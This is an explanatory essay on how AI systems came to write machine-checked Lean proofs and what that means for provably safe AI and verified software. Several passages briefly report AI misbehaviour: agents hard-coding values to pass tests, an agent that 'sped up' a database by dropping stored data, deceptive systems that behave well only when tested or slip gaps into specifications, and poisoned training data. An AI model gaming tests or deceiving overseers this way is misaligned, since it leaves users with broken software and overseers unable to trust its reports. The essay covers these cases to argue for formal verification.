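# What autonomous formalization of mathematics implies for provably safe AI

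## Machine-checked proofs and how AI came to write them

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of the proofs. The first ones date from the late 1960s. Mathematicians use them to settle whether long and delicate arguments hold. Engineers have used them to prove that software such as cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems does what its designers intended, as the software verification company Galois noted in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

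Formalization is the work of writing a statement and its proof in the language of a proof assistant. The obstacle has always been labour, because the work is slow and error-prone even for experts, and a single large theorem could take a team years. During 2025 and 2026, AI systems took over most of that work. In autonomous formalization, an AI system writes nearly all of the formal text without step-by-step human guidance, and projects that mathematicians expected to last years have taken weeks.

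Proofs that are easy to produce are relevant to two older hopes. One is verified software, which has a machine-checked proof that it meets a stated specification. The other, more ambitious hope is an AI system that comes with a proof of its own safety. Whether either is now closer depends on what a machine-checked proof establishes and what it assumes.

### What the machine checks

Most of the recent work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura originally developed at Microsoft Research to certify that code is free of bugs (Kontorovich, 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come*). Lean can also certify theorems because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which a statement corresponds to a data type and a proof to a program that produces a value of that type. Lean checks the proof by type-checking the program.

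A formal statement is a claim written so exactly that a machine can tell what would count as a proof of it, but it need not be true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A few lines of Lean define a statement named Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition even though the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. However, no proof of it will compile. This kind of mistake does little damage, since somebody eventually notices that the proof cannot be finished. The mistakes to worry about produce statements that are true and easy to prove but are not what anyone meant.

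A formal proof is text that leads from axioms and earlier results to the statement being proved. Lean checks each line as the author enters it, either accepting the step or marking an error, and displays "No goals" when the proof is complete. To postpone part of the argument, the author can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean accepts the rest with a warning. Announcements of finished proofs therefore mention that the proofs contain no "sorry".

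Kontorovich uses a textbook proof that √2 is irrational to show how much ordinary proofs leave out. Suppose √2 = m/n, where m and n are whole numbers that are not both even. Then m² = 2n², so m² is even. Therefore m is even, and 4 divides m² = 2n². So n² is even, and n is even too, which contradicts the assumption. A trained reader can follow this at a glance. A formal version must also prove that m and n can be chosen so that they are not both even, and that every whole number not of the form 2k has the form 2k + 1. AI tools wrote most of Kontorovich's formal version, which is 140 lines long.

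All 140 were unnecessary, because the theorem was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems, and could simply have been cited. Hundreds of contributors built Mathlib, which held roughly two million lines in September 2025. With it, people writing proofs don't have to start from the axioms each time. Mathlib also supplies definitions, and the meaning of a formal statement about primes or continuous functions depends on how those terms are defined. So a statement that rests only on Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked, is much easier to trust than one that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions.

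The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof step, decides whether a proof is accepted. The rest of Lean, including the automated procedures that fill in parts of an argument, is large and may contain errors, but the kernel still has to check whatever proof it produces. Kernels have bugs too, and AI models have become good at finding them. As a further precaution, Lean's developers recommend exporting the finished proof and running it through several independently written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

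The kernel checks only the text of a proof, so nobody needs to trust its author. This makes proof assistants well suited to AI models. A language model makes mistakes at some rate, and in mathematics mistakes compound. Kontorovich calculates that a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes a 1,000-step argument correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If a proof assistant checks the steps, a bad one fails at once and the model can try again, as often as its budget allows.

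Kontorovich would not rely on a system that wrote 100 papers a day of which 99 were correct, because someone would have to check all 100 to find the bad one. But he would rely on a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided that readers could understand the formal statements well enough to see that they contain no mistranslation.

### Four links between a proof and a safe system

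That condition matters more when the proof concerns a piece of software or an AI system. Any claim that a system is proved safe depends on four links:

1. From people's intention to the specification. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. It has to mean the same as the intention it stands for, a property called faithfulness.
2. From the real system to the system model. A proof is never about a running machine. It is about a formal description of the program, the machine or the environment, and that description has to match the real thing.
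3. From the system model to the specification. This is the proof proper, which shows that anything fitting the description meets the specification.
4. From the proof to the checker. The checker has to be right when it accepts the proof.

A proof assistant handles only the third link. The other links belong to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the proof to mean what people think it means.

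A sorting routine shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a routine f that puts a list of numbers x in order, and writes this specification: for every x, if i and j are positions in the output f(x) and i comes before j, then the number at i is no larger than the number at j. In other words, the output is in order. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no positions and so the "if" never applies. A proof assistant will correctly certify that program. The proof is vacuous, meaning it is valid but useless, here because its assumption can never hold.

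The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that every number occurs in f(x) exactly as many times as in x. The empty-list program now fails on the input [3], because 3 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. The new condition would not have been enough alone either, since a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together the two conditions determine the output, because for any x exactly one list is both in order and a rearrangement of x. Few systems are this easy to specify exactly, and even this specification covers only the output. A program that tries every possible ordering of x until it finds the sorted one also satisfies it, though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. A programmer who cares about speed has to specify that too.

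A system model can fail to match the system even when the specification is perfect. For example, the routine might decide which of two numbers is larger by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If the system model treats whole numbers as unlimited in size, this method is provably correct. But many real programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. Subtracting −2,000,000,000 from 2,000,000,000 should give 4,000,000,000, which does not fit. On typical hardware the result wraps around to −294,967,296, and the routine puts the larger number first, even though the proof is valid for the system model.

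Autonomous formalization makes the third link easy to establish. An engineer with a good enough AI system can get a proof that f meets its specification with little effort, and can get one for the empty-list program just as easily. The effect on the other links is still open. AI systems might also draft specifications, compare system models with real machines and help to verify the checkers, or they might produce formal text faster than anyone can read it. Patrick Shafto, who runs a mathematics programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, lists four challenges for large-scale work, including whether the formal statement is the same as the informal one and whether the proof really proves it (Shafto, in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*). Guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda that seeks a checkable guarantee of an AI system's safety, needs all four links, with a system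 model that covers the world the AI system acts on.

### From the prime number theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

The Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups with an odd number of elements, illustrates how much work formalization used to take. Fifteen people needed six years to formalize it, according to 韩 (2026) in the China Science Daily report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

AI systems first worked on machine-checked proofs as assistants. When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois found that it could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager". In September 2025 the company Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem. The theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the strong form also bounds the error of the estimate. According to Lichtman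 and Han's *Gauss* (2025), the proof completed a challenge that Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set in January 2024. It was about 25,000 lines long and contained some 1,100 theorems and definitions.

Gauss had human help. Math, Inc. credits it with most of the statements and proofs, with "targeted human scaffolding" and human review of key lemmas. According to Kontorovich, the mathematician Jared Lichtman broke the argument into small pieces, which Gauss translated and proved.

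The human share of the work shrank quickly. In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began formalizing Viazovska's proof of the densest sphere packing in eight dimensions. Gauss completed the final stages in February 2026 (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, 2026). The team had estimated that finishing with existing tools would take another six months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks, expanding the whole project from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026). For that second case, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American.

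Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger task. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and draws on a large body of modern number theory. An earlier version had a gap that took a year to repair. Buzzard had been leading a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, and the work was expected to take years. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized it in 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

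The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University, made the project workable. It keeps a graph of how theorem statements depend on one another, so that dozens of agents can choose what to prove next and work in parallel. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and attaches a plain-language description to each statement so that agents can find and reuse it. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early.

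People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote "no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement" of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document to the release. The agents still relied on earlier human work. They built on Mathlib, followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. They wrote the 29,511 intermediate theorems themselves. Errors in those statements are less of a concern for the final result, because if a statement is wrong, either its proof fails or it turns out to be useless later in the proof. Only the goal and the definitions it uses have to match what people mean.

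Axiom, another company, set out to formalize what is probably the longest proof people have ever written, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. By August 2026, a Tsinghua University team had used an AI workflow to formalize one early piece of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, and three other theorems in about seven months. 韩 reported at the start of September that one member of the team still thought the full classification was a long way off. On 26 October, Axiom released a formalization of the full classification, which has 43.1 million lines and took 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

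People had a larger role here than in the Fermat run. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents and gave them an initial blueprint of the argument. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors. The agents could not have succeeded just by transcribing the literature, because the work found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed fixing, as well as many misprints and dropped hypotheses. The most substantial fix concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof takes an alternative route.

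Fermat and the classification were known theorems, but AI systems had also begun to produce new mathematics in bulk, some of it accompanied by Lean code. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. The papers fall into 372 groups of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

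Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though in dozens of cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. By then, three papers had been withdrawn over a sign error, the sort of error a kernel catches, and none of the three had Lean code. Three cases are too few to say much about how reliable the rest are.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, implies essentially the best possible error bound for the count of primes that the strong prime number theorem estimates. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean rather than a conventional paper, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

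*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right situation in which to try them. Near the end, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The two therefore collaborated on the mathematics, whereas in the Fermat run the ideas were already in print.

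Within a day, people who had not worked through the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could certify that it was correct. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the library containing the proof, two tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

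Not every mathematician finds this satisfying. Benjamin Friedman wrote about OpenAI's papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a week before the Riemann announcement. He accepts results verified in Lean, but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority and no substitute for convincing oneself. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they do not learn that from 17 million unread lines. An engineer who wants a guarantee about a system does not need anyone to understand the proof, as long as it proves the right statement and the model fits the system.

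## The case that cheap proofs make guaranteed safe AI practical

Some AI safety researchers were planning around machine-written proofs years before such proofs were available. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that society could be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, only by refusing to run any AGI that had not been proven to obey human requirements. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI progress in theorem proving to make provably safe systems "increasingly routine to implement".

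Their evidence in 2023 was thin by present standards. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of the theorems in the library of Metamath, another proof assistant, and two years later a group at Meta had reached 82.6%. From this they guessed that theorem proving was where several other fields of AI had been around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them. The formalizations of 2026 showed that this was a good guess.

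Tegmark and Omohundro use a bioterrorism scenario to show what the proofs are for. A terrorist group asks an AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to synthesize the DNA, and spreads the virus by drone. Under their proposal, no machine involved would act without a proof of safety. The design software would not release the virus design, the data centre's chips would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesizer would not start, and the drones would not take off.

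A year later 17 researchers, including both of them and the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defined the agenda more broadly and gave it its name. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from the weakness of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

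### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where it simplifies, err on the side of caution.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and how much risk of the others society will tolerate.
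- The verifier works out how well the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that picks the AI system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns every pair of π and m a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. If the number is the probability of a violation, the guarantee reads:

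P(π violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every probability distribution that m allows,

where ε is the small risk that society has agreed to accept.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people don't always know the odds. They may know that a component fails once in a million uses, but they often have no basis for assigning a single probability to what a person will do. A cautious world model can instead include everything a person might do, and the specification must then hold in each case.

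In a toy example, an AI controller drains a water tank that is 100 centimetres deep and starts with at most 80 centimetres of water. Every minute the controller releases a tenth of the water, and then rain adds between 0 and 8 centimetres. This is the world model, which assigns no probabilities to the amount of rain. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the depth is at most 80 centimetres at the start of a minute, it is at most 0.9 × 80 + 8 = 80 at the end, so it never passes 80 and the guarantee holds with ε = 0. If the world model also allows heavier rain, with a probability of at most one in a billion in any minute, the chance of an overflow within a year (525,600 minutes) is at most about 0.05%.

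Both guarantees apply only to the world model. In a storm that adds 12 centimetres a minute, the depth rises towards 120 centimetres and the tank overflows, even though the proof is still valid.

### Grades of assurance

Few real systems are as simple as a tank. Dalrymple and colleagues accept imperfect versions of each of the three parts, and grade them by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table shows some of their levels.

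| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models formally verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
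| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes formal proof |

Level 5, the highest level for world models, has no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. For the verifier, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 8 is a search that can run for a limited time and then report how much it has not covered.

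A single system can mix levels. Engineers might describe a car's sensors very rigorously and the pedestrians around it much more loosely. The paper also argues that partial successes would be worth having, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in permitted places. Each of these needs only a narrow specification. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is far harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

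Level 10 of the verifier scale has the same requirements as level 9, plus one more: people must be able to read and check the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, and the whole agenda depends on their argument for that view.

### The argument from easy checking

The argument runs as follows:

1. Finding a proof is hard. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length.
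2. Checking a proof is easy. Metamath has a checker of about 300 lines of Python whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof, Tegmark and Omohundro note.
3. As with Lean's kernel, the abilities and motives of whoever found the proof make no difference to the verdict.
4. People can therefore leave the search to an AI system they do not trust, even one far more capable than they are, and refuse to act on anything that arrives without a valid proof.
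5. They then need to understand and trust only the checker and the statement that it checks.

Step 4 attracts people who worry about very capable AI. When people judge an AI system's answers, a more capable system is harder to supervise, because it can find wrong answers that look right. When a sound checker judges them, a more capable system just finds more proofs. *Provably safe systems* lets AI write the program and the proof but never the checker. In the tank example, the whole certificate is the number 80. Anyone can confirm with one line of arithmetic that it works, no matter who suggested it or why.

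Step 5 also covers the specification and the world model, because the statement being checked contains both. People therefore have to understand them too, and for an AI system that acts in the open world they could be very large.

The argument also assumes that a proof exists. Tegmark and Omohundro appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that sequence. The logic is sound, but it does not limit the length of the proof. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a proof that checked them one by one would be too long to be useful.

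They expect shorter proofs because of how people write software. Good programmers have an argument in mind for why their code works, and they build large programs from small parts, each with its own argument. An AI prover can formalize those arguments one at a time, which also shrinks the search. Finding one long proof would mean searching 2²ⁿ possibilities, but finding two proofs of half the length means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of a trillion. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem worked in a similar way.

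Nobody writes a neural network with such an argument in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this. The inner workings of neural networks seem to them too messy to verify, so they expect that most of the powerful programs society deploys will not be neural networks. Training a network would still discover the algorithms, but AI systems would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code, together with a proof. They call this part of their plan controversial, and it relies on methods for extracting algorithms from trained networks that were at an early stage in 2023.

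Dalrymple and colleagues would avoid the problem by having a verifier examine each output before it takes effect, a design often called a gatekeeper. The AI system itself can stay a black box. If it proposes a DNA sequence, for example, the verifier has to bound the risk that the sequence has harmful uses, but nobody has to prove anything about the network that proposed it.

### Proof-carrying code

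The division of labour between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker is older than modern AI. Tegmark and Omohundro trace it to proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the late 1990s and set out in a 1998 thesis. It addresses the everyday problem of how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's rules. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. It does not need to know who wrote either one. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the rules.

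Early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to any property that people can specify, now that AI can find proofs too complex for people to write. They would also build it into hardware, so that powerful chips run only programs that carry a valid proof. Regulation would then resemble drug approval, where a company must demonstrate safety before selling a product, except that the chips would enforce the rule.

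### What cheap proofs supply, and what is still missing

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they judged that machine learning already beat people at discovering algorithms in many areas. They wanted people to keep writing the specifications, with help from AI, and called the last two tasks "the really hard steps".

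seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, is the standard example of how difficult such proofs are. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that the proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, nobody could seriously propose proofs for power grids or for every program that a data centre runs. People who hold this view therefore see autonomous formalization as the missing ingredient, because it removes the labour that had confined proofs to small and unusually important programs.

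Dalrymple and colleagues had sketched how an AI prover might be trained. One model would translate statements from the mathematical and computer science literature into formal language, and another would try to prove them. If a formal statement was provable and as useful for later results as its informal original, the translation would count as correct and both models would train on the result. The prover would learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the world and be less able to seek power.

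Claude, which formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, is instead a general-purpose model that knows a great deal about the world. Safety can therefore no longer rely on the prover's ignorance and depends more on the checker.

Proving at scale is only one of three hard problems identified in the 2024 paper. The other two are building accurate, readable world models and writing precise specifications. *Provably safe systems* adds a list of physical components that do not exist yet, including sensors whose readings are provably valid and hardware that provably detects tampering.

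The authors expect AI to help with the remaining problems too. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates conflict, so that people can choose between them. Language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to audit. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, the authors reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate prediction is possible. That is reasonable, but a model accurate enough for an AI system to plan with may be impossible for people to read. The authors concede that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

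Checking helps less with specifications than with proofs. A proof checker would reject a bad proof from a deceptive AI system, but the system could still mislead people by drafting a specification with a gap that nobody notices, like the one that let the empty-list program through.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to developing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper, launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 restatement of the programme's thesis, that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that developers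 should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

One part of the programme would build tools for writing world models, specifications and certificates, another would train AI systems to use the tools, and the third would apply the results. In April 2025, nine teams were to start developing quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

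Then ARIA cancelled the training part and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained the decision in a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and the skills the programme had planned to pay for now looked likely to develop without its funding. Dalrymple also suggested that AI companies could train their models on the programme's tools. A model can learn to pass software tests without solving the underlying problem, but this is much harder when a trusted kernel checks its work, because a proof has to cover every case.

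ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. The programme had set out to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense only if developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market, a hypothesis that AI progress has falsified, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient.

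By November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. Under the call's terms, teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group tries to break what they build in each sprint. Ammann's letter also proposed proof checkers as a target, since more will depend on them as AI writes more of the proofs.

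The theoretical work still extends beyond software. Some of it concerns neural certificates, which serve the same purpose as the number 80 in the water tank example. For a neural network that controls a power grid, nobody may be able to write a full proof of stability, but training might find a compact mathematical function whose existence implies stability and which a small checker can confirm. Ammann hopes to move from cybersecurity to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

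ARIA stopped paying for AI provers because it expected to get them for free, which supports half of the 2023 forecast. The other half, a gatekeeper in front of a powerful AI system, has not yet had a real test. ARIA set that demonstration aside because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, and did not report that the approach had failed technically. For now, most of its new applied work would look the same if the only aim were better software.

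Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand and audit. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and that the programme has not yet settled whether it can assume frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

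### What this view predicts

If proofs have been the bottleneck, guarantees should spread beyond software as proofs become easier to produce. The first guarantees would cover components such as firewalls and cryptographic code. Later ones would cover AI systems that run physical equipment, with a machine-checked risk bound and a world model that regulators have been able to read and dispute. Those who think the benefit is verified software expect the spread to stop before AI systems that act in the open world. Others think proving was never the main obstacle and doubt that easier proofs would speed up the spread much.

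The views also differ over what happens as AI grows more capable. One side argues that because proofs are easy to check, a stronger prover is useful even if nobody trusts it, and that it should also help people write better specifications and world models. The other side expects stronger AI mostly to find the gaps in those specifications and models. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in for "harm" that works well in ordinary situations can fail once a capable system optimises against it, so more capable systems may need more accurate specifications.

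## The case that the benefit is verified software, not verified AI

Engineers have known for decades how to prove programs correct, but they have rarely done it because it takes too much work. A second view is that making proofs easier will change ordinary software first, because engineers can already specify much of what they want from it. AI safety would then benefit mainly because the computers that AI runs on, and the ones it might attack, would become harder to break into.

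Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that, for most systems, living with bugs costs less than proving that there are none. This is partly because users bear most of the cost of bugs, so developers have little incentive to remove them. But proofs would have been too expensive for most developers even if they had to pay for all the damage. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

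### What proofs cost by hand

The usual baseline is seL4, a small operating-system core whose proof dates from 2009. It has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a working day. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including designing and writing the system. It also notes that the proof covers only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines because it leaves out the startup code.

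For that price the team got a proof that everything the C code can do is something the specification allows. The specification is an abstract description of how the system responds to each request. The proof pairs states s of the C program with states σ of the description, by a relation R, and shows that:

if R(s, σ) holds and the program can step from s to s′, then the description can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

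If the two start out paired, they stay paired however long the system runs. So seL4 never crashes, never loops endlessly while handling a request, and never allows a buffer overflow, a common attack that writes past the end of a block of memory. This assumes that the hardware and the C compiler work correctly.

The team spent most of its effort on invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every step, like the 80-centimetre limit in the water tank. It proved more than 150 of them. During verification, the team also found 144 defects in the C code, after 16 had already been found through earlier use of the system.

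CompCert deals with the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Compilers have bugs, and a bug there can undo whatever engineers have proved about the source code. The theorem in Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, covers every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B, where a behaviour includes all of a program's inputs and outputs:

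if the compiler turns S into C, and S behaves as B without going wrong, then C behaves as B.

Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem. Ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people care about. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, reports that the work took four person-years and 50,000 lines of Rocq, and other published figures range from three to six person-years. CompCert now handles almost all of the C language and produces code for four processor families.

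### Cheaper proofs and more code that needs them

AI has already cut the labour sharply in some cases. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, describes an early case. Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of the compiler in about 96 hours, whereas a comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer chose which part to do next and explained the reasoning in plain words when the model got stuck, but wrote no proof code. The model had the earlier proof to imitate, and a proof without one would probably have needed more help.

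AI also creates more code that needs proofs. De Moura (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Google and Microsoft report that AI writes 25–30% of their new code, and that programmers stop reading the code carefully once they find that it usually works. Even when people wrote the code, human review missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, for two years. De Moura also worries that a saboteur could tamper with a model's training data so that every program the model writes contains subtle flaws designed to get past the tests.

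De Moura's best example is a C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, but nobody has proved it correct, and it contains values hard-coded to pass its tests. A program can pass any fixed set of tests this way. De Moura writes that a proof cannot be gamed, but this is true only if the specification is good, as the empty-list program shows.

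Kleppmann would therefore rather have a proof than a human review. Programmers don't read the machine code that compilers produce, and with proofs they could stop reading AI-written source code too. The difficult part would then be the specification, which Kleppmann expects to be far quicker to write than a proof. The seL4 figures support this. The abstract specification took about four person-months, and the proof took 20 person-years. However, the team made some 300 changes to the specification during the proof, many because of bugs in the design.

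For programs that are hard to specify, De Moura suggests that an engineer write a slow program that is obviously correct and use it as the specification. AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. The sorting program that tries every possible ordering would be a good specification of this kind.

Proofs could speed up development. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests, but it would have failed at once if the agent had been required to prove that data survives. De Moura described proofs to Lorica as guardrails that let AI attempt optimizations engineers would consider too risky. Agents have worked this way on a compression library written in Lean, rechecking the proof after each change.

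Companies already expect demand for verified software. Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic now applies its mathematical agent Aristotle to software and hardware, and that a new company, &Truth, plans to prove AI-written programs correct in Lean.

### Patching and proving

In a single month of 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* treats this as bad news, because attackers can use such models too, and they need only one bug that the defenders missed. If a program has 450 exploitable bugs and its developers have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is 0.99⁴⁵⁰, or about 1%. Galois, which has a commercial interest in the answer, wants engineers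 instead to rule out whole classes of bug by proving the critical parts correct, such as the code that controls access or keeps programs out of each other's memory.

The argument assumes that new bugs will keep appearing. A program that nobody changes has a finite number of bugs, and defenders with good enough models might find every one that attackers could. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post addressed to philanthropists, reports that the cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers. The post calls this clearly wrong for the near future, partly because many organisations are slow to install patches. Medical devices, for example, need regulatory approval for software updates. This is a good reason not to rely on patches, but a hospital that is slow to install a patch will also be slow to install a verified replacement. Once the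 replacement is installed, though, the hospital should need fewer updates.

Patching on the necessary scale would also be expensive. Niplav's *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* considers using AI to fix the exploitable bugs in the open-source software the internet depends on. Its summary gives a median cost of about $1.9 billion, with a 5% chance that the cost is below $31 million and a 5% chance that it is above $168 billion. The volunteers who maintain this software would struggle with so many patches, and many of them distrust AI-written code. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, replies that the patches should come with proofs. The maintainers could help write the specification and would then have to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

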